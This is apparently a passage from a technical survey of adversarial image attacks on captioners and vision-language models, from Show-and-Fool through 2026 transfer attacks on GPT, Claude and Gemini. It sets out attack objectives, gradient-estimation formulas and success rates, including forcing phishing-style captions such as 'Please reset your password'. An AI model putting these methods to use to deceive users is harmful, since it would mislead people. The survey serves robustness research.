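The experiment supports the claim that attacks on the label don't carry over well to the caption, which is narrower than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. Their own attack succeeded 95.8% of the time with a perturbation of half a level per pixel value, so captioners hardly seem difficult targets once the attacker uses the right loss.

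### Copying another picture's features

If the embedding is what matters, an attacker could aim at it directly and ignore the decoder. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, did this. They chose a target picture instead of a target sentence and trained a second network to generate a perturbation that reduces

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x′)‖₂²

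where x′ is the target picture and φ(x) is the output of the encoder layer that feeds the decoder. If the difference reached zero, the decoder would get the same input as for the target picture and so generate the same caption. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but no knowledge of the decoder.

With the largest perturbations they tried, the caption exactly matched the target picture's caption in 64.1% of cases on Show and Tell and 66.7% on Show-Attend-and-Tell. This is a much stricter test than finding one related word, so the improvement over 22.4% and 34.5% seems real, even though the pictures and targets differed. (The paper's own comparison is a little muddled. It gives the success rate from one captioner with the perturbation length from the other.)

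Matching the features is still less efficient than using the decoder. On Show and Tell, the feature-matching perturbations had a mean ℓ2 length of 6.56, about three times that of Show-and-Fool, and succeeded less often. Because many different embeddings lead to the same caption, Show-and-Fool can search for the nearest one, while the attack by Aafaq and colleagues targets a specific one.

Their results may also help explain why Show and Tell resisted the 2019 attack. The gap between the two captioners, 44.0% against 99.3% in that study, shrinks to under three percentage points when the attack doesn't need gradients from the decoder. This fits the explanation that the gradient weakens as it passes back through the decoder's steps.

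### The rival claim to be first

Chen and colleagues, who posted their paper in December 2017, call it the "very first work" on adversarial examples for image captioning. Three months earlier, another group, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), had posted *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, which makes a similar claim for vision-language models in general. They attacked systems that answer questions about pictures, and also DenseCap, which finds regions in a picture and writes a short caption for each. Aafaq and colleagues credit this group with the first attempt to attack a captioner. The posting dates alone don't establish who was first, because the earlier paper had changed by April 2018, when its revised version included both sets of experiments. Show-and-Fool does seem to be the first attack to make a captioner describe a whole image with a sentence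 the attacker chose.

The attack on DenseCap kept the regions where they were and treated the target caption as the correct answer for all of them. In one example, the system correctly located several plates and labelled each one "a window on a building". The researchers tried five target captions on 1,000 pictures each and report 17 failures in 5,000 attempts. But they counted an attempt as a success if any of the top five captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. That is a low threshold, since unrelated captions averaged about 0.11 in Chen and colleagues' transfer test. For three of the five targets, the top caption matched exactly in more than half the pictures.

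The question-answering results show how strongly language limits an attack. On 100 hand-picked cases with a plausible wrong answer as the target, Xu, Chen and colleagues succeeded every time against both systems they tested. When the target didn't fit the type of question, such as a number in reply to "what colour", success fell to 7.8% and 4.6%. The choice of picture made little difference, since the attack worked on all 5,000 pictures for nine of ten question-and-answer pairs and on none for the tenth. Chen and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing only targets that their captioner had already produced.

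*Adversarial Video Captioning* (2019) extended Show-and-Fool to a video captioner and reported cosine similarities of up to 0.981 between the output and the chosen caption. Large vision-language models have since replaced captioners of this generation.

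## Exact captions forced on OpenFlamingo

The sentence-level attack that worked on Show and Tell in 2017 also works on captioners built around large language models. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023), Schlarmann and Hein ran it on OpenFlamingo, an open-source vision-language model with 9 billion parameters. OpenFlamingo combines a CLIP image encoder with the language model MPT-7B, which receives the encoder's features through extra layers. The attack was white-box, using gradients through the whole model.

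### A third party and an honest user

Schlarmann and Hein consider a third party who alters a picture and publishes it. An honest user later gives the picture to a VLM and believes the caption, which might repeat false news or send them to a malicious website. Because the user can also see the picture, the changes must be hard to notice, so Schlarmann and Hein limited them to 1/255 or 4/255. Much of the other work on attacking VLMs in 2023 concerned users who want harmful text from a model. Those users can change a picture as much as they like because they don't need to hide the changes from anyone.

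The experiments leave out two difficulties that a real third party would face. The researchers computed each perturbation with the same prompt that the model later received, but a third party can't know what a user will ask. Websites also often compress and resize pictures, which may erase changes of one intensity level, and the researchers report no tests on such pictures.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a caption. Chen and colleagues had already tried this loss on older captioners, but here each word's probability depends on the prompt as well as the picture. An untargeted attack raises the loss for a human-written caption of the picture, and a targeted attack lowers it for the attacker's sentence. Schlarmann and Hein used APGD for both, usually with 500 steps, the most their computing resources allowed.

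### Losing the right caption

On 1,000 COCO pictures, the untargeted attack cut OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score from 84.01 to 9.59 at 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255. The researchers also shuffled 1,000 human captions among the pictures 100 times and got an average score of 3.01, so the model's captions at 4/255 scored slightly worse than human captions written for other pictures. Shuffled human captions still share everyday phrases with the right ones, while some of the model's outputs were very odd. It captioned a field of horses "Pitbull getting a flu shot" and some giraffes with "spider web" over and over.

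The attacks also reduced accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, from 34.72% to 1.92% at 1/255. Adding four unaltered example pictures with captions to the prompt hardly helped on COCO, where the score at 1/255 was 11.30.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

A targeted attack counted as a success if the output contained the whole target sentence, even with extra words around it. The table gives success rates after 500 steps.

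| Target sentence | Pictures the attacker changes | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | the only picture | 51.66% | 100% |
| "Please reset your password" | the main picture, but not the four examples | 53.2% | 100% |
| "Please reset your password" | all five pictures | 86.0% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | the only picture | 4.0% | 83.8% |
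| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | the main picture, but not the four examples | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | all five pictures | 23.2% | 100% |

An attacker who changes all five pictures can adjust five times as many pixel values, but must also control the user's examples.

The researchers also varied the number of steps, using 100 pictures and a budget of 1/255:

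| APGD steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Ten steps roughly halved caption quality, yet none of the 100 pictures produced the target sentence. (The paper doesn't say which sentence this was, but the 56% at 500 steps suggests the short one.)

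Some of this contrast comes from the scoring. CIDEr drops a little with each wrong phrase, while the success rate counts a caption only if every word is right. A picture that yields "Please reset the" counts as a failure, so the 0% may hide partial matches.

Targeted attacks are also harder than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong caption, and one wrong word often spoils the rest. One attacked picture of horses produced the caption "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." Once the caption begins with "A giraffe", the language model adds a plausible enclosure without further help from the attacker. In a targeted attack, the language model's predictions are often an obstacle, because the target word has to become more probable than the word that would normally come next.

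The long sentence has more words that can come out wrong, eight instead of four. If every word failed independently at the same rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 0.5166², or about 27%, but the measured rate for the long sentence was 4%.

One likely reason is that a single perturbation has to raise the scores of all the words at once. Suppose the scores of n target words depend linearly on the image, with gradients g₁ to gₙ that are equally large and unrelated. The perturbation ε sign(g₁ + … + gₙ) then raises each score by about 1/√n as much as an attack on that word alone could. That is 50% for four words and 35% for eight. Quadrupling ε more than makes up for this reduction, which fits the jump from 4% to 83.8%.

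The wording probably matters too. After "Please reset your", "password" is already a likely next word for a language model, whereas "A person suffers" could continue in many ways. With only two target sentences, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of wording. All the 500-step rates are lower bounds, since the step table shows that a longer search succeeds more often.

### Four later studies and their designs

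Researchers have since asked which features of a VLM or its prompt change these results. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked only the image encoders of three VLMs, including LLaVA, which feeds CLIP features to a language model through a small connecting network. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) built a series of LLaVA-type models, changing one part at a time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared LLaVA with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked the encoders of four newer open models.

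| Study | Gradient computed through | Steps | ℓ∞ budgets, in 255ths | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | whole model | 500 | 1, 4 | CIDEr, answer accuracy, exact target sentence |
| Cui and colleagues | encoder | 20 or 40 | 8, 51 | caption retrieval, answer accuracy |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | whole model | 100 | 4, 8, 16 | CIDEr, answer accuracy |
| Fox and colleagues | whole model | 5 to 30 | 2 to 255 | answer accuracy, leniently matched |
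| Zini and colleagues | encoder | 50 | about 13, 26, 51 | another language model's judgement of meaning |

These differences can outweigh differences between models. Three of the studies tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA at 8/255 on VQAv2, a large set of questions about COCO pictures. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% in Fox and colleagues' test, from 78.4% to 64.4% under PGD in Cui and colleagues', and from 75.4% to 33.6% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues'. The models are nearly the same, so most of the gap must come from the attacks and the scoring. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the most informative.

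### The question asked alongside the image

In one experiment, Bhagwatkar and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to the captioning prompt. The table gives COCO CIDEr scores, with the attacked images perturbed by APGD at 8/255.

| Added to the prompt | LLaVA 7B, clean images | LLaVA 7B, attacked | LLaVA 13B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 119.02 | 12.54 | 6.98 |
| A statement that the image is perturbed | 64.11 | 54.05 | 114.65 |
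| A statement that it could be perturbed | 112.78 | 91.46 | 113.54 |
| An unrelated sentence | 108.00 | 88.45 | 111.13 |
| A string of random characters | 120.90 | 94.61 | 111.69 |

Random characters, shown in the last row, helped about as much as the warning, so the model can't have needed to understand the warning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention when they can't relate their inputs to each other. A simpler explanation is that the researchers apparently computed the perturbations for the original prompt and changed the prompt afterwards, and almost any change to the input made the perturbations less effective.

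If so, the warning is a weak defence, because an attacker who expects it can include it when computing the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues require every new defence to be tested against this kind of adaptive attack, but the results don't include such a test. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests nearly the same warnings, so the idea is still in use.

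*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) found that a perturbation made with a single prompt transfers poorly to other prompts. Using more prompts helps, but the benefit soon levels off. The paper's method, CroPA, also changes the prompts during the search for a perturbation to make the attack harder, so the perturbation has to work against difficult prompts. The resulting perturbations transferred better across prompts than those made by simply using more prompts.

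This weakens the third-party scenario without ruling it out. The 51.66% and 100% figures for OpenFlamingo apply when the attacker knows the user's prompt. That is plausible for a program that captions every picture with a fixed prompt, but much less so for a person typing their own questions.

The attack's effect also depends on what the question is about. Cui and colleagues asked each VLM for a caption and used it to search all the COCO captions, counting a success if the top result belonged to the right picture. PGD at 8/255 cut BLIP-2's success rate from 32.3% to 1.4% and LLaVA's from 36.6% to 13.1%. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.8%. The researchers propose that the attack makes the model worse at identifying the main object but leaves it able to answer questions about other things. They also note that the text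 of a ScienceQA question is often enough to answer it.

The second explanation may account for much of the apparent robustness. A model that doesn't use the picture can't be misled by it, and the study doesn't report how the models score without one. LLaVA's accuracy also fell least on questions starting with words such as "is" or "can". Cui and colleagues attribute this to those questions being about other parts of the scene, but many of them have yes-or-no answers, which a model can often guess.

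In another test, Cui and colleagues added a description of the correct object to the prompt and asked BLIP-2 what the main object was. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 28.6% to 87.5%. Under the stronger APGD attack at 51/255, it reached 98.4%, slightly above its 97.7% on unaltered pictures. The model was probably ignoring the altered picture and taking its answer from the description, as the researchers suspect.

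### Encoder resolution and language-model size

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared encoders that take larger and smaller images, keeping the same 7-billion-parameter language model. SigLIP is a relative of CLIP, also trained on pairs of images and texts. These are COCO CIDEr scores under 100 steps of APGD:

| Encoder and image width | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 116.35 | 87.07 | 6.32 | 3.33 |
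| CLIP, 336 pixels | 119.02 | 30.20 | 12.54 | 13.88 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 118.69 | 59.67 | 7.32 | 4.31 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 124.11 | 12.53 | 6.90 | 3.15 |

At a budget of 4/255, the scores of the higher-resolution models fell far more. The linear explanation predicts this, since a 336×336 image has 2.25 times as many values as a 224×224 one, and each value can contribute to the attack. At the larger budgets, most scores are so low that the differences between them mean little.

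The attack also seems to have fallen short in some cases. The 336-pixel CLIP model scored slightly higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, which shouldn't happen with a good attack, because the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows. At 4/255, plain PGD lowered this model's score to 18.54, while APGD lowered it only to 30.20. The smaller CLIP model's score of 87.07 is also hard to reconcile with the result for OpenFlamingo, which uses the same type of encoder and fell to 19.39 after 100 steps at only 1/255. The low-resolution models may therefore be less robust than they look. The results still support the paper's conclusion that higher resolution doesn't reliably protect a model.

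A larger language model didn't help consistently either. With the 336-pixel CLIP encoder and a perturbation budget of 8/255, moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered the COCO score under attack from 12.54 to 6.98 but raised VQAv2 accuracy from 26.7% to 33.6%. The paper's tables for the other budgets contain many identical figures for both sizes, so they add little evidence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the encoder, so a larger language model still receives damaged features.

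Adding a second encoder does not protect a model from these attacks. In a model that combined CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, the researchers perturbed only DINOv2's copy of the picture and left CLIP's copy clean. The COCO score at 8/255 still fell from 113.75 to 5.99. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the score fell from 125.94 to 25.23.

### LLaVA against Llama 3.2 Vision

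Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision may be more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy dropped by fewer points under strong attacks. On 500 VQAv2 questions, attacks with a budget of 255/255 lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 36.0 points and Llama's by 10.2. They suggest that Llama's cross-attention layers or its much larger training set might explain the difference.

The evidence for this ranking is poor. Llama answered only 42.8% of the questions correctly before any attack, compared with the 75.2% Meta reports, so it had fewer points to lose. Fox and colleagues suspect they prompted it in the wrong format or prepared the images differently. At 8/255, a more realistic budget, the ranking reverses. Llama lost 9.8 points, or 23% of its original accuracy, and LLaVA lost 8.4 points, or 10%.

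The attack was probably weak as well. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Some of these answers must have been guesses, and the scoring was generous, accepting any answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one. But Llama also did better at 128/255 (37.4%) than at 8/255 (33.0%), which suggests the search missed the best perturbations. The printed loss formula includes the image and the question but no answer, so it isn't clear what the attack was making less likely.

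### Attacks on the encoder alone

An attack on the encoder avoids the prompt problem because it doesn't use a prompt. Zini and colleagues perturbed a picture to move its embedding towards that of a target picture, as Aafaq and colleagues had done with older captioners. If the two embeddings matched perfectly, the attack would work whatever the user asked, but the attacker controls only the subject of the caption, not its exact words.

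The targeted attack was tested on 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, using a separate language model to check whether the resulting description matched that of the target picture. The untargeted attack pushed the embedding away from the original and was tested by whether the description changed in meaning.

| Model | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
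| Granite-Vision 3.2, 2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM, 7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Newer open models are evidently still easy to mislead, but these rates can't be compared directly with OpenFlamingo's. The smallest budget is three times Schlarmann and Hein's larger one, and its perturbations are harder to call imperceptible. Matching a meaning is also a looser goal than forcing an exact sentence. Yet the targeted rates are lower, perhaps because this attack, like the one by Aafaq and colleagues, has to reach one specific embedding.

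Phi-3.5-Vision isn't robust in general, since untargeted attacks change its description 93% of the time. Zini and colleagues describe it as highly robust to targeted attacks, which succeed 2% of the time. That 2% may be little more than chance, because about an eighth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds and two random pictures will both show dogs more than 1% of the time. Quadrupling the perturbation size limit didn't raise the targeted rate, which suggests that the search was failing for some other reason. The same 50 steps may suit some encoders better than others.

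The method's main advantage is that it needs less computation. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder attack took about 100 seconds. The same encoder makes up 18% of the parameters in that model but only 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter version, according to Zini and colleagues. They didn't test whether a perturbation made on the small model also misleads the large one, and they leave transfer between VLMs to future work.

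## From public encoders to closed vision-language models

An attacker usually can't see the weights of the model they want to fool. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on public encoders such as CLIP and tested them on six other image-to-text models. For each ImageNet photograph, they picked a random COCO caption and tried to make the models describe the photograph as the caption did. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. By default, they asked the models "what is the content of this image?", because their attacker controls the picture but not the prompt.

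### Three objectives

Let f be a public image encoder and g a public text encoder, both with embeddings scaled to length 1, so that a dot product is a cosine similarity. The attacker's target is a sentence c. The text-matching objective moves the picture's embedding towards the sentence's:

maximise f(x + δ) · g(c) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Image matching needs a target picture, so a public text-to-image model h, usually Stable Diffusion, draws the sentence. The attack then compares two pictures:

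maximise f(x + δ) · f(h(c)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The drawn picture stays fixed, so the attacker needs gradients only through f. Aafaq and colleagues had matched image features similarly, but with the victim model's own encoder.

The query attack works on the victim's answers. If p(x) is the text that the victim returns for picture x, the objective is

maximise g(p(x + δ)) · g(c) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

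Here the attacker can't use back-propagation, because p is a black box.

### Estimating a gradient from answers

Write F(x) for the similarity between the victim's answer and the target sentence. The attacker adds a small random change σu to the picture, asks again, and notes how much F has moved. After N such trials, the estimate is

∇F(x) ≈ (1/Nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x)] uᵢ

Each direction is multiplied by the change it caused in the similarity F, so directions that lowered F count negatively, and the results are averaged. If a picture has two pixel values, for example, F might rise by 3 per unit of the first and fall by 1 per unit of the second. Moving along (1, 1) then changes F by 2, which contributes (2, 2), and moving along (1, −1) changes it by 4, which contributes (4, −4). The average is (3, −1), which is the true gradient, and the attacker needed only the two changes in F to compute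 it.

The gradient estimate is very noisy for real pictures. With 150,528 pixel values and 100 random directions, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically about √(100/150,528), or 0.03. Zhao and colleagues therefore started the query attack from a picture that image matching had already perturbed. On UniDiffuser, one of the six models they attacked, a suitable combination of image matching and the query attack beat either one alone at the same total budget.

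They also claim that the estimate becomes exact as the random changes shrink and their number grows. That holds for a smooth function, but a text answer often stays exactly the same when the picture barely changes, so nearly every difference would be zero.

### A higher surrogate score that transfers worse

On the surrogates, text matching was far more successful. These are average similarities to the target sentence, measured with CLIP ViT-B/32 on 50,000 photographs:

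| Picture | Similarity to the target sentence |
|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph, no perturbation | 0.142 |
| The photograph after image matching | 0.302 |
| Picture drawn from the sentence | 0.313 |
| The photograph after text matching | 0.570 |

Four other encoders gave the same order. If the surrogate score predicted transfer, text matching should have won easily, but it did worse on all six victims. The next table compares the victims' answers with the target sentences, averaged over five CLIP text encoders:

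| Victim | No attack | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

These scores compare text with text, so they are higher than those in the first table. Even unrelated sentences score 0.39 to 0.46. The text-matching results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical on all five encoders, so one set may have been copied by mistake. Neither kind of matching had much effect on Img2Prompt or LLaVA.

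Zhao and colleagues suspect that text matching overfits to the surrogate, and the surrogate's scores suggest how. Even a picture generated from the target sentence scores only 0.313, an angle of about 72 degrees, because CLIP is trained only to place a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, so pictures and sentences can stay well apart. Text matching pushes the photograph to 0.570, or 55 degrees, which is closer to the sentence than pictures of the subject normally get. Other models have learned to interpret the embeddings of ordinary pictures, so there is no reason to expect them to treat this unusual one as the surrogate does. Image matching targets the embedding of an actual picture, and its score is slightly below the generated picture's.

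Queries improved every result, most of all on Img2Prompt. But the query attack maximises almost the same score that the researchers used to measure success, so the table probably overstates how well the attack works. The paper doesn't report how often an answer described the target.

### The same attacks with a language model as judge

*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) repeated the two matching attacks and used a language model to check whether each answer resembled the target. It also introduced its own method, of the same name, which recaptions the perturbed image at every step and combines text and image embeddings.

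| Victim | Text matching | Image matching | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 69.3% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| SmallCap | 22.1% | 47.1% | 56.8% |
| UniDiffuser | 80.2% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA, 7B | 3.0% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 2.7% | 3.6% | 12.3% |

Image matching is again better wherever either attack works reasonably well. The judge's results also show that a CLIP score alone is a poor measure of success. An older attack raised the average score on UniDiffuser from 0.402 to 0.534, but its success rate was only 8.1%.

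Even the LLaVA rates may be too high. The paper's formula gives one point for an answer that resembles the target and half a point for any other wrong answer. Chain of Attack misled the smaller LLaVA on 28.4% of pictures and has a success rate of 14.5%. If the table follows the formula, only about 0.6% of the answers resembled the target, and the rest of the success rate comes from half points.

### Matching parts of a picture

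An encoder's overall embedding compresses a whole picture into one vector, so a perturbation can match that vector without reproducing much of the target's detail. M-Attack, published in 2025, also matches local regions. It takes random crops, resizes them, and compares their embeddings, so that separate parts of the photograph have to carry features of the target. The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

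Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that neighbouring patches of a picture have very similar embeddings, so crops mostly repeat what the overall embedding already contains. Their FRA-Attack separates the patch embeddings into components that vary slowly and quickly across the picture, and matches the quick ones. It also weakens the finest-grained part of the input gradient, which they consider specific to the surrogate.

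Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, instead group similar patches into clusters. Their method, IAU-FOA, looks for the pairing of clusters between the two pictures that gives the closest overall match, and relaxes the pairing for clusters that have no good counterpart. It also varies brightness and colour balance during the search.

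These refinements matter less than the number of surrogates. All the recent attacks average over several encoders, for the reasons given earlier for classifiers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with one, M-Attack's success rate fell from 23–49% to 1–2% on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and FRA-Attack's fell to 6–23%. Zhao and colleagues' original image matching scored 0% or 1% on six closed models, on 100 pairs of pictures. Much of the progress since 2023 therefore seems to come from using several encoders, and local matching adds to it.

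### One perturbation for every picture

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used many more surrogates, in pools of 16, 32 and 64 public CLIP-type encoders. They looked for a single universal perturbation that moves any picture's embedding away from its original position. Running 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the search uses a few at a time and favours the ones the perturbation has fooled least so far.

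They tested it at 12/255 on four open VLMs whose encoders were not in the pool. For captioning, "success" is the percentage by which the CIDEr score falls, so no judge is involved. These are the results on COCO:

| Victim | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, 3B | 34.1% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA, 7B | 9.4% | 21.0% | 29.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3% | 23.2% | 28.6% |
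| BLIP-2 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 64.1% |

LLaVA keeps most of its score after a 29.6% drop. That percentage measures the fall in the score, not the share of captions that were wrong. Schlarmann and Hein's white-box attack, which used a separate perturbation for each picture, cut the score of a larger OpenFlamingo by 89% at only 1/255. The universal perturbation had very little effect on some combinations of model and task. MiniGPT-4, for example, lost just 4.0% of its accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions about pictures.

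The size of the encoder pool seems to matter far more than how encoders are chosen from it, though Huang and colleagues credit their selection method. In tests on CLIP classifiers, going from one surrogate to a pool of 16 raised the average success rate from 48.4% to 69.2%. Picking encoders from the pool at random gave 66.9%. The type of encoder matters too. Perturbations computed on transformer encoders could fool convolutional ones, but those computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers.

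### Closed models in 2026

The two 2026 studies of targeted attacks used nearly the same test. Each had 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures and a budget of 16/255. The victim model captioned the perturbed picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two captions were. A score of about 0.5 or more counted as success. Where both groups ran the same attack on the same model, the table gives Yuan and colleagues' figure first.

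| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 41.2% | 46.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4%, 21.9% | 37.9%, 38.3% | 44.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | – | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 24.5% | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 29.6% | – | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 32.3% | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1%, 42.5% | 62.9%, 63.0% | 72.9% | 74.4% |
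| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 64.5% | 76.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.3% | – | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.9% | – | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 47.5% | 50.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 52.5% | – | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.3% | – | 81.2% |

The groups' figures for M-Attack and its successor agree to within two points, so they are fairly trustworthy. No independent group has checked the figures for IAU-FOA yet. Jia and colleagues also chose some of its settings by looking at results on the six commercial models in their main test, which a real attacker without access to those models' answers couldn't do. But IAU-FOA also did well on the five models they added in August 2026, averaging 66.7%.

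Some newer models resist these attacks better. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 is far below the 90% claimed for GPT-4o and its contemporaries. M-Attack-V2's success rate was 13 to 21 points lower on the three GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5, and IAU-FOA's was 8 to 14 points lower. Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to fool than Opus 4.8, while the newer Gemini model was slightly easier to fool than the older one. These results don't show whether the companies hardened their models on purpose, since a new encoder or a different way of resizing images could have the same effect.

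Letting the model reason before it answers did little to stop FRA-Attack. With reasoning, the attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% of pairs on GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual features before the reasoning starts.

Among the open models tested, Gemma 3 27B stood out for its resistance. No attack scored above 30.2% on it, while FRA-Attack reached 87.1% on GLM-4.6V. Gemma may be even more resistant than these scores suggest, because four older attacks scored 9% to 16% on it but 0% to 2% on every other model. That gap looks more like a quirk of how the judge scores Gemma's captions than like successful attacks.

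Simple filters give partial protection. Jia and colleagues tested six of them on 100 pairs, with these average success rates for IAU-FOA on the six main commercial models:

| Treatment of the picture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned compressor | 61.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
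| DISCO, a learned purifier | 58.7% |

These 100 pairs were easier to attack than average, since the success rate without a defense was 75.0% on all 1,000. A basic median filter did about as well as the learned methods. The attack apparently didn't account for the filters, so an attacker who expected one might do better. But the JPEG result suggests that ordinary compression by a website wouldn't reliably remove perturbations of this size.

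An untargeted attack only has to make the model's description wrong. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4, as judged by a vision-language model. They used 1,000 photographs for captioning and a stated budget of 8/255. But in the formula as printed, 8/255 is an average over the picture, so the attack can change the objects that a caption mentions by more than that. If a fifth of the budget is spread evenly over the picture and the rest falls on a quarter of it, the limit in that quarter is about 27/255. The comparison with older attacks that had to stay within 8/255 everywhere is therefore not quite fair.

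### A shared subject at 16/255 and an exact sentence at 1/255

With perturbations limited to 1/255, the white-box attack on OpenFlamingo forced a short target sentence about half the time. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on six closed models with a limit of 16/255. These results don't show that the closed models are easier to control, because IAU-FOA's limit was 16 times as large.

| | OpenFlamingo, 2023 | Closed models, 2026 |
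|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel value | 1 level | 16 levels |
| What the attacker can read | all the weights, and the prompt | only public encoders |
| What counts as success | the whole target sentence | a caption similar to the target picture's |
| Who decides | an exact text match | GPT-4o |

To the extent that a model is linear, multiplying the perturbation budget by sixteen moves its scores sixteen times as far. For OpenFlamingo, quadrupling the budget was enough to raise the rate to 100%. In the tests described earlier, people noticed larger perturbations more often.

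The judge also makes the goal easier. Jia and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as meaning that the two captions share a main subject. If the target picture shows a brown dog asleep on a red sofa, "a dog resting indoors" would probably pass. Attacks would almost always fail if an exact match were required, since embedding attacks don't control the caption's wording. The judge still rejects unrelated captions, given that the four older attacks scored 0% or 1% on the closed models. Closed models are harder to attack because the attacker has to compute the perturbation without using the victim model.

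So the 2026 results are good evidence that an attacker without a closed model's weights can change what the model identifies in an image, using a perturbation that people may notice, but not that the attacker can make it output a chosen sentence. The OpenFlamingo result doesn't show that an attack at 1/255 would work without the weights.

### Why transfer is uneven

Perturbations optimised through a whole VLM often fail on other VLMs, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as typically model-specific. Perturbations optimised against encoders transfer better, but the size of their effect still depends heavily on the model being attacked.

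Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to models relying on different parts of a picture. For each model, they marked the most important fifth of the image patches. They then measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches both had marked divided by the number marked by at least one. The overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, and 0.112 between LLaVA and the same CLIP encoder. The LLaVA figure is about what two random selections would give. Patches chosen for their relevance to a caption had an overlap of 0.223 with LLaVA's, which is why the attack concentrates on them.

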